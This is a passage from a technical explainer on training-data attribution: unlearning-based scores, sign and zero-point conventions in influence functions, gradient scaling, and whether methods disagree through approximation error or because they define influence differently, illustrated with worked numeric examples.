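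For a simple logistic regression, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove that the descent-ascent solution and the retrained model can lie on opposite sides of the trained model. Stopping early doesn't help in that case, because every step towards the descent-ascent solution leads away from the retrained model. They exempt influence functions from this criticism, since those aren't designed to make the model worse on the forgotten data.

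The same fault could occasionally be useful for attribution. When the post and the advice column are each enough to teach the wrong answer, the post's removal score is zero. But a long ascent run on the post would probably suppress the answer, because it weakens what the model learned from both documents. The resulting score would predict the effect of deletion poorly, but it would be a reasonable hint that the post teaches the wrong answer.

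### From UnTrac to the unlearning of images

Isonuma and Titov built their method, UnTrac, on gradient ascent. They trained a language model with 125 million parameters on eight data sets, such as Wikipedia and a collection of books. Then they ran ascent on 10,000 examples from each data set in turn and measured the change in the loss on three kinds of harmful text. A variant, UnTrac-Inv, unlearns the harmful text and measures the loss on the training data. As a reference they retrained without each data set. They kept the number of training steps fixed, so the other seven filled the gap and the reference is partly a change of mixture. The table shows the correlation between the scores and the results of retraining when all eight data sets were the same size:

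| Method | Toxic text | Gender bias | False answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnTrac | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| UnTrac-Inv | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Influence function | −0.07 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Gradient product | −0.12 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

Unlearning did better than the two older methods in every column, but the evidence is weak. Isonuma and Titov chose their settings using the toxic text, which inflates the results in the first column. They acknowledge that eight data sets are too few for a correlation to be statistically significant, so they split each test into subsets and averaged the correlations.

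UnTrac's result depends heavily on the optimiser. The original experiments used Adam, which rescales each parameter's step by the size of its recent gradients. With plain gradient ascent at the same learning rate, the correlation on toxic text fell from 0.42 to −0.15. This is close to the gradient product's −0.12, as expected, because a short run of plain ascent approximately computes a gradient product. Adam's rescaling may have corrected for uneven curvature, but Adam also moves the parameters much further at a given learning rate, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the update's direction from that of its length.

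*Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2024) unlearns the query, a picture generated by a diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise step by step. The researchers raised the model's loss on that picture and scored each training image by how much its own loss rose. To protect the rest of the model's knowledge, they multiplied the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, an approximation of the curvature. They simplified this matrix to one number per parameter.

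They tested this by retraining from scratch for each of 110 generated pictures, leaving out the 500 highest-scoring of about 118,000 training images:

| Images left out | Rise in the generated picture's loss |
|---|---|
| 500 at random | 0.0035 |
| Top 500 by plain ascent on the picture | 0.0035 |
| Top 500 by visual similarity (DINO) | 0.0048 |
| Top 500 by the best influence-function method (D-TRAK) | 0.0054 |
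| Top 500 by unlearning with the Fisher matrix | 0.0056 |

Plain gradient ascent chose images no better than chance, so the method needed the curvature correction. Even the crudest form of that correction, using the Fisher matrix, was enough to slightly beat D-TRAK on this measure. However, removing the images D-TRAK chose changed the regenerated pictures more when compared pixel by pixel.

The method is slow because it recomputes the loss of every training image after each unlearning run. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, report 2.28 hours per query, while generating a picture takes 21.5 seconds. They first improved the scores by replacing the simplified Fisher matrix with EK-FAC, which raised the result in the test above to 0.0058. They then trained a search tool to reproduce the ranking. It takes under 20 milliseconds per query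 and scored 0.0053 on the same test. Because the tool learns only the order of the images, it can't show whether a handful of them carried most of the influence or thousands shared it.

Another successor, *Integrated Influence* (2025), unlearns the test example while keeping the loss on the training data low. It then uses the altered model's predictions to construct a baseline data set, against which it computes attribution scores.

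Serrà and colleagues' method, MUCS, is the most thorough revision so far. It continues to train a copy of the model on ordinary data while raising the loss on the generated picture. The loss can't count for more than that of an untrained network, and the process stops once it comes close to that level. This gives the unlearning a natural end point. The score for a training image is

$$\frac{L_{\text{after}} - L_{\text{before}}}{L_{\text{after}} + L_{\text{before}}}$$

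averaged over 100 noise patterns, with the same patterns for both models and all images. A diffusion model's loss varies a lot with the noise, and using different patterns for the two models cut performance by 19%, more than any other change they tried. Dividing by the losses also helped, by about 6%, but it means that the score is a relative change and no longer estimates how much any loss would rise or fall.

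They tested the methods on three image collections. For each of 20 generated pictures they removed the top 2% of the training images, up to 40% in total, retrained once without all of them, and regenerated the pictures. In the results below, 0.5 means that the pictures changed no more than after random removals, and 1 means that they always changed more:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench10 | COCO |
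|---|---|---|---|
| MUCS | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Best influence-function method | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Visual similarity (DINO) | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Wang and colleagues' 2024 method | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

The last row conflicts with the good results that Wang and colleagues reported on COCO images. Serrà and colleagues used a different kind of diffusion model and their own implementation. They also tuned the older unlearning method only on CIFAR-10, but tuned the influence-function methods on each collection. The near-chance results may therefore reflect bad settings. Even so, the older method isn't yet a dependable way to assign responsibility, because it worked for one team and failed for another after some tuning.

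All of these retraining tests removed hundreds of images or entire data sets. They support using unlearning to find influential groups, but they don't show how well it scores a single document such as the forum post.

### A retrained model still predicts what it never saw

Ascent also has the wrong target when the deleted data are a random sample, as Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* Suppose all the examples are independent draws from one population and the developer deletes some of them at random. The retrained model depends only on the examples that remain, so its expected loss on the deleted examples is the same as on new data. A retrained model that predicts new examples well will therefore also predict the deleted ones well.

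The retrained model's accuracy on the deleted examples is close to its accuracy on new data, even for a single deleted set. For a set of 5,000 examples, a bound by Mavrothalassitis and colleagues implies at most a 4% chance that the two accuracies differ by two percentage points or more.

Wu and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. They deleted 5,000 at random and compared retraining with several unlearning methods. The figures are average accuracies in percent:

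| Model | Deleted pictures | Remaining pictures | New pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 94.8 | 100.0 | 94.4 |
| After gradient ascent | 20.0 | 20.4 | 20.4 |
| After SalUn | 99.1 | 99.9 | 94.2 |

SalUn changes only the parameters that matter most for the deleted data. Gradient ascent wrecked the classifier, although it looks the most successful at forgetting in the first column. SalUn forgets too little. It classifies 99.1% of the deleted pictures correctly, whereas a model that had never seen them would get about 95% right.

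Language models can collapse in the same way. Niu and colleagues used ascent to remove 10% of the data in an unlearning benchmark. Afterwards, the model assigned an average probability of 0.06% to the correct answers to questions about the data it should have kept. They then used attribution to apply weaker ascent to examples whose gradients resemble those of the data to be kept, which raised the average probability to 17.5%.

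### An influence-derived direction that failed to delete

Wu and colleagues mainly wanted to test whether influence functions can be used to delete examples by altering the data. They adapted Deep Perturbation Learning (DPL), a technique developed to improve ordinary training. Their version first estimates $H^{-1}$ times the gradient of the deleted pictures, then works out how to alter the pictures so that training on them pushes the parameters in that direction, and finally trains briefly on the altered pictures.

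Before the final tests, they audited the code and found several faults:

- The code calculated the changes on randomly cropped, flipped and rescaled copies of the pictures but applied them to the originals, so a change could land on the wrong pixels.
- The changes to the labels were too small for the computer's number format to record, so the labels stayed exactly the same.
- In a separate test on a larger collection, Tiny ImageNet, the evaluation code left out a rescaling step that the model had trained with. The same model scored 57.6% with the step and 12.3% without it.

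They corrected the first fault and stopped using the label changes, so neither explains the results below. In the most favourable run on CIFAR-10, the model still classified every deleted picture correctly, while the retrained model classified 94.6% of them correctly. Wu and colleagues also averaged each model's gap from the retrained one over four measures: the three accuracies and a test for signs that the deleted pictures had been in the training data. The average gap was 4.4 for DPL and 1.7 for SalUn.

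They then fixed all the settings and repeated the test with three pairs of random seeds, each with one seed for the original training and one for choosing which pictures to delete. Compared with the same brief training on unaltered pictures, DPL increased the average gap by 0.063 and 0.033 in two pairs and reduced it by 0.011 in the third. That reduction was smaller than the threshold they had set for a practical improvement, and accuracy on new pictures fell by 0.33 points. DPL failed their criteria for deletion in all three pairs.

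This is good evidence against DPL but weak evidence against influence functions. DPL alters pictures, and there may be no alteration that produces the parameter change the formula specifies. The solver was also far from finished calculating that change. Its error was 98.5% of the starting value after 20 rounds and 98.0% after 80, and the picture changes from the two calculations had a cosine similarity of only 0.22. Wu and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to the direction that the released code computes, and say that a direction from a fully solved calculation might behave differently.

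Their tests also cover only random deletion. If a developer deletes every picture of a ship, a retrained classifier will no longer recognise ships, so low accuracy on the deleted pictures is the right result. Deleting every document that recommends antibiotics for flu is more like deleting every ship than deleting a random sample, so the retrained chatbot might well stop giving the wrong answer.

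## Why signs and zero points differ between definitions

The forum post can get a positive score from one method and a negative score from another for three reasons. One method may measure the effect of adding the post and the other the effect of removing it. One may use the loss on the wrong answer and the other its log-probability. Even if both of these choices match, the methods may have different zero points, so that their scores differ by an offset. The first two differences are conventions, and multiplying one method's scores by −1 removes either of them. The offset is not a convention, because it depends on what happens to the other documents when the post gains or loses weight.

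### Reversals that cancel

A score's sign reverses if the method removes a document instead of adding weight to it, or if it measures loss instead of log-probability. Making both changes leaves the sign the same. Documents that support an answer therefore get positive scores from a method that reports how much removal raises the loss, and also from one that reports how much extra weight raises the log-probability.

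In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) give two influence formulas whose scores have opposite signs. The first is the standard influence function for the loss on the query, so a positive score marks a document that makes the answer less likely. The second, which they use for their own calculations, keeps the minus sign but replaces the loss with the log-probability, so a positive score marks a document that makes the answer more likely. The 100 most influential documents they list for each query are therefore those that most strongly support the answer, but a reader who applied the first formula would get the answer's strongest opponents.

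Their results show that they used the right sign. They took 40 research papers from the public training data of the language model OLMo 2 and mixed them with other documents to make a pool of 10,000. When the query was a paper's abstract with some words blanked out, that paper ranked first in 77.5% of cases and in the top three every time. With the opposite sign, the papers would have been at the bottom of the list.

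A similar check is to score the query as if it were a training example. If the behaviour measure is the query's log-probability, the query's upweighting score for itself is $g^\top M g$, where $g$ is the gradient of the query's loss and $M$ is the inverse of the damped curvature matrix. This score is positive unless $g$ is zero, so a negative result means that the sign is reversed or the calculation is wrong.

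Adding and removing are exact opposites only to first order, which is the sense in which Grosse and colleagues treat them as equivalent.

### Removing the same number in two ways

An offset is easiest to see in a made-up example with four training numbers, 1, 3, 5 and 7. The model has one parameter $\theta$, which it fits by minimising the average loss plus a penalty:

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-x_i)^2 \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$$

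The numbers average 4, so the slope is $(\theta - 4) + \theta$. The best fit is where this is zero, at $\theta = 2$. Without the penalty, it would be 4. We measure behaviour by the fit itself, so we don't have to choose between loss and log-probability.

The curvature is 2, and the gradient of the loss on a number $x$ is $2-x$. The upweighting score is therefore $(x-2)/2$. The mixture score subtracts the average gradient, $2-4=-2$, from the gradient on $x$, which makes the score $(x-4)/2$.

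Now remove the 3. The remaining numbers add up to 13. If their losses are still divided by 4, the slope is $(3\theta-13)/4+\theta$, and the fit falls to 13/7, or 1.857. If their losses are divided by 3, the slope is $\theta-13/3+\theta$, and the fit rises to 13/6, or 2.167. The same calculation for every number gives:

| Number | Upweighting score | Mixture score | Fit after removal, dividing by 4 | Fit after removal, dividing by 3 |
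|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 2.143 | 2.500 |
| 3 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 1.857 | 2.167 |
| 5 | +1.5 | +0.5 | 1.571 | 1.833 |
| 7 | +2.5 | +1.5 | 1.286 | 1.500 |

The original fit was 2, so a number has a positive removal score if removing it lowers the fit below 2. The 3 has a positive score when we divide by 4 and a negative score when we divide by 3. Researchers call both calculations leave-one-out. Both are exact, and both rank the numbers 7, 5, 3, 1.

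The score for the 3 changes sign because 3 is above the fit of 2 but below the average of 4. The 3 pulls the fit up, so removing it without reassigning its weight lets the penalty move the fit closer to zero. If the losses are instead divided by the number of remaining points, which is three, those points take over its weight. Their average is 4.33, so they pull the fit up more than the 3 did, and the fit rises.

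### Where the offset comes from

Dividing by the new number of examples turns removal into a mixture perturbation. The mixture objective is $(1-\varepsilon)J+\varepsilon L_k$ plus the penalty, where $J$ is the average loss over $n$ examples and $L_k$ is the loss on example $k$. Setting $\varepsilon=-1/(n-1)$ gives

$$\frac{n}{n-1}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n-1}L_k \;=\; \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i\neq k}L_i$$

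which is the average loss over the remaining examples. In the example $\varepsilon$ is −1/3, and the 3 has a mixture score of −0.5, so the fit changes by +0.167. This is exact, because the fit here changes in a straight line with $\varepsilon$. Removal that still divides by 4 is upweighting with $\alpha=-1/4$. The estimated change is −0.125, close to the true −0.143.

The general case follows from the same two substitutions. Let $u_k$ be the upweighting score of example $k$ and $\bar u$ the average of these scores over the training data. The mixture score is $u_k-\bar u$. To first order, the two removal scores, with positive again meaning that the example's presence raises the behaviour measure, are

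$$\frac{u_k}{n}\;\;\text{(still dividing by } n\text{)}\qquad\qquad \frac{u_k-\bar u}{n-1}\;\;\text{(dividing by } n-1\text{)}$$

The two scores differ in sign exactly when $u_k$ lies between zero and $\bar u$. In the example, $\bar u$ is 1, and only the 3, with a score of 0.5, falls in that range. The signs still differ with more data, even when removing one document is a tiny step, because both scores shrink roughly in proportion to $1/n$.

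The size of the offset depends on how training ended. At a minimum with a penalty $R$, the gradients of the average loss and the penalty cancel, so

$$\bar u \;=\; -\nabla B^\top H^{-1}\nabla J \;=\; \nabla B^\top H^{-1}\nabla R$$

This is the rate at which the behaviour measure rises as the penalty weakens. In the example, weakening the penalty raises the fit from 2 towards 4. Without a penalty, $\bar u$ is zero at a minimum of the loss, but if training has not finished, the drift from further training shifts the scores in the same way.

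An offset mostly changes the signs of weak scores, so it matters to an investigator who counts supporters and opponents, but one who reads only the top ten documents will seldom notice it. In the example, upweighting gives three supporters and one opponent, while the mixture perturbation gives two of each. Li and colleagues found nearly identical rankings with many conflicting signs in a penalised classifier. An offset would produce this pattern, but they don't identify the cause.

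An offset doesn't change the ranking of single examples, but it can change the ranking of whole sources. Suppose the 5 comes from one website and the 1, 3 and 7 from another. The upweighting scores add up to 1.5 for the first website and 2.5 for the second, while the mixture scores add up to 0.5 and −0.5. The order reverses because the offset is applied once for the first website and three times for the second. Comparing the average score per document avoids this.

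In a retraining experiment, the code determines whether the remaining documents take on the removed document's weight. A retraining test can therefore give the opposite sign from an upweighting score even if neither contains an error.

### Signs in published formulas

Papers also define leave-one-out differently. Sindlinger and colleagues remove an example from the sum of losses but still divide by $n$, which matches the influence function they derive from it. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) divides by the number of examples in whichever data set is used for training, so removing one increases the weight of the others. But it estimates the effect of removal as $-1/n$ times the upweighting score, which keeps the other examples' weights fixed. The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, and the objective has no penalty, so the difference disappears. It could return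 if training stopped early or the objective included a penalty.

*CUPID* scores the demonstrations used to teach a robot a task by estimating their effect on the robot's expected return, where a success counts as +1 and a failure as −1. The robot attempts the task, and the method calculates how each demonstration affects the log-probability of each action the robot took. It then multiplies these effects by the outcome of the attempt. If a demonstration makes the actions in a failed attempt more likely, that attempt therefore lowers the demonstration's score.

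Counting a failure as 0 instead of −1 would halve the effect of each demonstration on the expected return but keep its sign. Adding a constant to a behaviour measure doesn't change the scores, because the constant cancels when one model's behaviour is subtracted from another's. Adding a constant to the scores themselves, however, moves their zero point.

The table lists the conventions in several papers. Here $L_q$ is the loss on the query, $f$ is any behaviour measure, and $\rho$ is the expected return. The table gives Koh and Liang's formula as Zhang and colleagues quote it.

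| Work | Behaviour measure | Formula | Meaning of a positive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang | Loss on the query | $-\nabla L_q^\top H^{-1}\nabla L_k$ | Extra weight raises the loss |
| Grosse and colleagues | Any measure, such as a loss or logit | $-\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\nabla L_k$ | Extra weight raises the measure |
| Agia and colleagues, influence on performance | Expected return | $-\nabla \rho^\top H^{-1}\nabla L_k$ | Extra weight raises the return |
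| Agia and colleagues, leave-one-out | Any measure | $\frac{1}{n}\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\nabla L_k$ | Removal raises the measure |
| Sindlinger and colleagues | Loss on the query | $\nabla L_q^\top H^{-1}\nabla L_k$ | Removal raises the loss |
| Gordon and colleagues, susceptibilities | Any measure tied to one part of the network | $-\text{Cov}[f,\,L_k-J]$ | A larger share raises the measure |

Multiplying the two removal formulas by −1 makes a positive score mean that the example's presence raises the behaviour measure, as in the other rows.

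Multiplying susceptibilities by a constant does not make them comparable with the other scores, because a susceptibility of zero represents the average example. Readers cannot recover uncentred scores from centred ones, because centring removes the average. But anyone with uncentred scores for the whole training set can centre them by subtracting their average. Readers of a paper that publishes uncentred scores can therefore use either zero point.

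### Scaling gradients to unit length

Many methods modify the formulas above by first scaling every gradient to a length of one, so that only its direction counts. Sindlinger and colleagues do this to stop a few unusually large gradients from dominating the scores. *Influcoder* (2026), which trains a small model to imitate influence rankings, gives the same reason. According to *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026), LESS, a method for choosing fine-tuning data, does it so that an answer doesn't dominate merely because its length affects the size of its gradient.

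To include the curvature, Sindlinger and colleagues first multiply each gradient by $H^{-1/2}$, a square root of the inverse Hessian. Call the results $\tilde g_q$ for the query and $\tilde g_k$ for the training example. Their ordinary score is the dot product $\tilde g_q^\top \tilde g_k$, and the scaled score is the cosine similarity

$$\frac{\tilde g_q^\top \tilde g_k}{\lVert\tilde g_q\rVert\,\lVert\tilde g_k\rVert}$$

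Dividing by the length of the query's gradient doesn't change the ranking for that query, but you can no longer tell from the scores whether the training data affects one query more than another. Dividing by the length of the example's gradient can change the ranking. Suppose the query's gradient has length 1. The forum post's gradient has length 10 and a cosine of 0.2 with the query's, and the advice column's has length 0.5 and a cosine of 0.9. The post has the larger dot product, 2 against 0.45, but ranking by cosine puts the column first.

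The scaled score still corresponds to a perturbation, but a different one. Dividing by $\lVert\tilde g_k\rVert$ is the same as giving each example an extra weight of $1/\lVert\tilde g_k\rVert$ instead of an equal one, so the column gets 20 times as much extra weight as the post. Each document in effect gets the weight it needs to move the model by a fixed distance, where a step counts for more in directions where the loss curves sharply. The cosine then measures how much of that movement affects the query.

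Cosine similarity may suit someone looking for documents that teach a particular thing, but a cosine near 1 doesn't mean that the document has a large effect. For example, a post that the chatbot has already learned well has an upweighting score close to zero, but its cosine could still be near 1. The sum of cosines also doesn't predict how much the loss would change if a developer removed a group of documents.

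Scaling only divides by positive numbers, so it cannot change the sign of any score. In the example with four numbers, the gradients are one-dimensional, so scaling leaves only their signs, and the upweighting scores become −1, +1, +1 and +1. Subtracting the average gradient before scaling gives −1, −1, +1 and +1. The 3 then ties with the 1 instead of the 7, so with scaling, the choice of zero point affects the ranking as well as the signs. Subtracting the average after scaling gives −1.5, +0.5, +0.5 and +0.5, which leaves the 3 with a positive score.

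Scaling can also change the sign of a difference between two scores. Sindlinger and colleagues use pairs of sentences such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". They subtract each training sentence's score for the wrong sentence from its score for the right one, so a positive result should mark a training sentence that favours the right form. But they scale the two query gradients separately. Suppose the right sentence's gradient has length 1, the wrong sentence's has length 3, and a training sentence's gradient of length 1 has cosines of 0.5 and 0.3 with them. The difference between the cosines is +0.2, but the difference between the dot products is 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4. The training sentence then counts as evidence for the right form even though it supports the wrong one more strongly. Two sentences that differ by one word may well have gradients of similar length, in which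 case this would mostly affect weak differences.

### Searching both ends of the ranking

When the sign of a score is uncertain, some researchers check both the highest and the lowest scores. *STRIDE* leaked mathematics problems into the training data and tested whether a method could find the training copy of each one. For LoGRA, a gradient method, it searched the 100 highest and the 100 lowest scores, because such methods can give strongly negative scores. LoGRA found the copy for 62.1% of the problems, compared with about 1.1% for a random choice.

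One contaminated model had 45 leaked problems. Copies of 15 of them were near the top of the ranking, and copies of another 12 were near the bottom, with large negative scores. The other 18 copies had scores close to zero. Searching only the top would have found 15 copies instead of 27.

The copies that LoGRA detected were split between the top and bottom of the ranking. A wrong sign convention would have put them all at the bottom, and an offset would not have changed their ranks, so neither explains the split. The copies have the same text as the queries, and if their gradients were also the same, the score would be $g^\top M g$, which cannot be negative. The gradients therefore probably differed, perhaps because the software formatted or truncated the two texts differently, or because the calculation was inaccurate. *STRIDE* doesn't explain the negative scores. Searching both ends of the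 ranking makes sense for finding leaked problems, but in this test the sign did not reliably show whether a copy supported the answer.

*STRIDE*'s scores were never negative in the test, so its 100 lowest were exact zeros. A copy found among them was there because the method had measured no influence from it, not strong opposition. The search was the same for both methods, but their lowest scores meant different things.

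The sign also changes between the paper's definition and its calculation. The paper defines the response to a group of examples as the loss with the group minus the loss without it, which is negative if the group helps. The accompanying text calls this the change in loss from removing the group, which would be positive for a helpful group. The algorithm measures how far the loss drops when the model is steered towards the group, which is also positive.

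### What a reported score must state

A reader can interpret a score's sign only if the report names the behaviour measure and says whether the score describes the effect of including the example or of leaving it out. For a removal score, the report must also say whether the other examples keep their old weights or share the removed example's weight, and whether the penalty and the number of training steps stay the same. If the scores are centred, it must say which average was subtracted and which data that average was taken over. It must also say whether the gradients were scaled and, if so, whether any centring came first.

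A full statement of the forum post's score might read: "Extra weight on the post raises the log-probability of the wrong answer at a rate of 0.020, with all other weights fixed and no centring or scaling. The average score over all training documents is 0.005." Subtracting the average from the post's score gives its mixture score, 0.015. A news story with an upweighting score of 0.003 would have a mixture score of −0.002, so it would weakly support the wrong answer under the upweighting definition and weakly oppose it under the mixture definition.

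## Whether methods disagree through error or because they ask different questions

Two methods may rank the investigator's documents differently even if both measure the log-probability of the wrong answer about antibiotics and use the same sign convention. One of them may be inaccurate, which a better calculation would fix. Or both may be accurate about different things, for instance because one retrains the chatbot and the other takes a single gradient step, and then a better calculation would not remove the disagreement.

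The two causes can occur together. If each method estimates some exact quantity, then

$$\text{estimate}_1 - \text{estimate}_2 = (\text{estimate}_1 - \text{exact}_1) + (\text{exact}_1 - \text{exact}_2) + (\text{exact}_2 - \text{estimate}_2)$$

The outer brackets are approximation errors, and the middle one is specification mismatch. If two methods share a definition, the middle bracket is zero, so when they disagree, at least one must be wrong. Li and colleagues point out that we can't tell from the disagreement alone which method is wrong.

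### Better curvature improves the scores

Researchers have commonly blamed approximation error, and with good reason, because practical methods simplify the Hessian drastically. But influence functions assume a fully trained model with a single best solution, so it wasn't obvious that a more exact Hessian would help with neural networks. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, tested this on networks small enough for the full Hessian. They used 1,617 training pictures of handwritten digits and retrained 5,000 times per setting, on 100 random halves of the data with 50 seeds each. Then they computed the LDS of influence functions with five versions of the curvature, each simpler than the one before:

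1. The full Hessian.
2. The Gauss–Newton matrix.
3. The same matrix without the interactions between layers.
4. EK-FAC, which finds directions within each layer by assuming that the layer's inputs are unrelated to the gradients at its outputs, and then measures the curvature along those directions.
5. K-FAC, which uses the same directions but skips the measurement.

More accurate curvature generally went with a higher LDS. The table shows how much each simplification contributed to the total error in the curvature and to the total loss of LDS, after 10 and after 1,000 passes through the data:

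| Simplification | Curvature error, 10 passes | LDS lost, 10 passes | Curvature error, 1,000 passes | LDS lost, 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss–Newton | 3.5% | 71.6% | 0.04% | 5.2% |
| Dropping links between layers | 6.7% | 13.1% | 8.3% | 47.0% |
| Separate layers to EK-FAC | 29.6% | −2.3% | 50.7% | 8.7% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60.2% | 17.6% | 41.0% | 39.2% |

The step from EK-FAC to K-FAC caused 60.2% of the curvature error after 10 passes, 58.1% after 100 and 41.0% after 1,000. But a large curvature error doesn't always lower LDS much. After 10 passes, the Gauss–Newton matrix added only 3.5% of the error but accounted for almost three quarters of the lost LDS. Near convergence the five versions gave similar results, so a better curvature approximation helped little.

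Hong and colleagues warn that the ranking of the methods may not carry over from these tiny networks to larger ones. The results after 10 passes are also among the least certain. The researchers discarded directions with almost no curvature instead of using damping, and they didn't test how much that choice affected the results.

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* improves the calculation on larger models with a method called ASTRA. An influence function needs the vector $x$ that solves $(G+\lambda I)x = \nabla B$, where $G$ is the Gauss–Newton matrix, $\lambda$ the damping and $\nabla B$ the gradient of the behaviour measure. ASTRA starts from EK-FAC's answer, checks how far it is from solving the equation, and corrects it:

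$$x_{t+1} \;=\; x_t - \eta\,(P+\tilde\lambda I)^{-1}\bigl[(G+\lambda I)x_t - \nabla B\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is the remaining error, $\eta$ is the step size, $P$ is EK-FAC's approximation of the curvature, and $\tilde\lambda$ is its damping. Because $P$ is close to $G$, the corrections are about the right size in directions of both high and low curvature, and the method usually converges in fewer than 200 steps.

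ASTRA's influence functions reached an LDS of about 0.5 in many settings, and averaging the scores from several separately trained models often raised this to 0.6. On a convolutional image classifier, where EK-FAC makes extra assumptions, ASTRA with averaging reached 0.6, against 0.25 for influence functions with EK-FAC, though some of that gain may come from the averaging. The researchers suggest that the main obstacle is the calculation in some settings and, in others, an assumption such as there being a single best solution, which averaging over models partly makes up for.

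Their analysis also shows that error and mismatch can be hard to separate. Stopping the older iterative method, which lacks EK-FAC's correction, after $J$ steps has almost the same effect as adding $1/(\eta J)$ to the damping. With a step size of 0.1 and 100 steps, the extra damping is 0.1, which largely suppresses movement in directions whose curvature is well below 0.1, and these flat directions turned out to matter a great deal for the LDS. The result is an unfinished calculation for someone who wanted the original damping, but it is also nearly the exact first-order answer to a different question, in which a stronger penalty keeps the parameters near their present values.

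Another remedy is to differentiate through the training run itself, as MAGIC does. MAGIC had a far higher LDS than EK-FAC on GPT-2, but that difference doesn't measure approximation error alone, because MAGIC also uses a different counterfactual training process. Mlodozeniec and colleagues connect the two approaches by deriving influence functions as a limit of differentiating through training, without assuming a convex loss.

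### Exact scores that disagree

To show that mismatch matters, one has to make approximation error negligible and see whether disagreement remains. In September 2026, Li and colleagues did this with a logistic regression on FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. A penalty on large parameters gives the model a single best solution, and they trained until the gradient's length was below $10^{-12}$. Each run had 20,000 training examples, of which they scored 1,000 candidates for each of 1,000 queries. They changed one part of the definition at a time and averaged the results over three seeds:

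| Comparison | Kendall's tau | Overlap of top 5% | Sign agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss and soft margin | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Loss and hard margin | 0.747 | 0.934 | 0.820 |
| Loss and logit | 0.408 | 0.792 | 0.569 |
| Removal and upweighting by 0.00001 | 0.980 | 0.941 | 0.784 |
| Removal and upweighting by 0.0001 | 0.964 | 0.899 | 0.782 |
| Removal and upweighting by 0.001 | 0.914 | 0.794 | 0.775 |
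| Removal and upweighting by 0.01 | 0.842 | 0.683 | 0.763 |
| Removal and upweighting by 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.593 | 0.749 |
| One gradient step and five steps | 0.957 | 0.914 | 0.992 |
| One gradient step and inverse Hessian | 0.043 | 0.384 | 0.517 |

The first three rows compare behaviour measures after the same gradient step. The hard margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. The soft margin always rises when the loss falls, so it gives the same ranking as the loss once the signs match.

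A made-up example shows how scores based on loss and on a logit can disagree even when both are calculated exactly. Suppose the query is a shirt, to which the model gives a probability of 0.50 for shirt, 0.45 for T-shirt and 0.05 for coat. The training example is a coat, to which the model gives 0.05 for shirt, 0.20 for T-shirt and 0.75 for coat. A gradient step on the coat changes the query's logits by −0.05, −0.20 and +0.25, times a common factor that depends on the step size and on how similar the pictures are. Leaving out that factor, the shirt's logit falls by 0.05, but its log-probability rises by about 0.05 because the T-shirt's logit falls much further. The coat therefore counts as harmful if the score measures the shirt's logit and as helpful if it measures the loss.

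In the rows for removal and upweighting, the size of the extra weight matters. If the training loss is an average, as in the usual formula, each of the 20,000 examples has a weight of 0.00005. Adding 0.1 to an example's weight is then like adding 2,000 copies of it, so it is unsurprising that this ranks examples differently from deleting one copy. At the smallest extra weight, a fifth of the ordinary one, the two rankings are nearly the same. Li and colleagues conclude that removing and reweighting an example generally define different influence quantities. That is correct for large changes in weight, but the experiment gives little reason to worry about the rankings from small changes in a convex model.

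The largest disagreement, in the last row, is between taking one gradient step on an example and re-optimising with a little extra weight on it. The two rankings are almost unrelated, with a tau of 0.043. Re-optimisation divides by the curvature, which a single step doesn't do. The damping added to the inverse Hessian in this comparison probably isn't the cause, because damping makes re-optimisation more like a plain gradient step. The top of the two lists matches better than tau suggests, with about 19 of the top 50 candidates in common, where chance would give two or three.

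Li and colleagues also held the definition fixed and compared estimates with exact values. For a single gradient step, the first-order estimate of the change in loss ranked examples less accurately as the step size rose from 0.01 to 1. The estimate for the logit stayed accurate because this model's logit is linear in its parameters. So approximation error is also real, and it grows with distance from the trained model.

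### Whether every score is exact under some definition

A supporter of the error view can object to classifying the last row as a mismatch, because few people want to know what one more gradient step would do to a chatbot. Developers often use the gradient product as a substitute for retraining that takes less compute. If it ranks documents very differently from how retraining would, it is a bad estimate of retraining's effects.

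The way Li and colleagues treat similarity scores strengthens this objection. Such a score compares the features of the query, $\phi(q)$, with those of a training example, $\phi(x_k)$, and doesn't involve any change to training. But one can construct a change that fits it. Take a model whose output is $w^\top\phi(x)$, and let a gradient step raise its output on the training example, whatever the example's label. The weights move from $w$ to $w + \eta\,\phi(x_k)$, and the output on the query changes by

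$$\eta\,\phi(q)^\top\phi(x_k)$$

This is the similarity score times the step size, so the score is the exact answer to a counterfactual question. But such a question can be constructed for almost any method, so constructing one is not enough to defend a method against the charge of error.

The mismatch view should therefore apply only when someone has a reason to care about the definition apart from its agreement with the score. Removing data and retraining meets that condition, as does further training of a finished model. Raising an output regardless of its label is mainly useful for showing what similarity scores leave out.

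### The same ranking with different signs

In the FashionMNIST results with the smallest extra weight, removal and upweighting rank the candidates almost identically (tau = 0.980) but give opposite signs to 21.6% of them.

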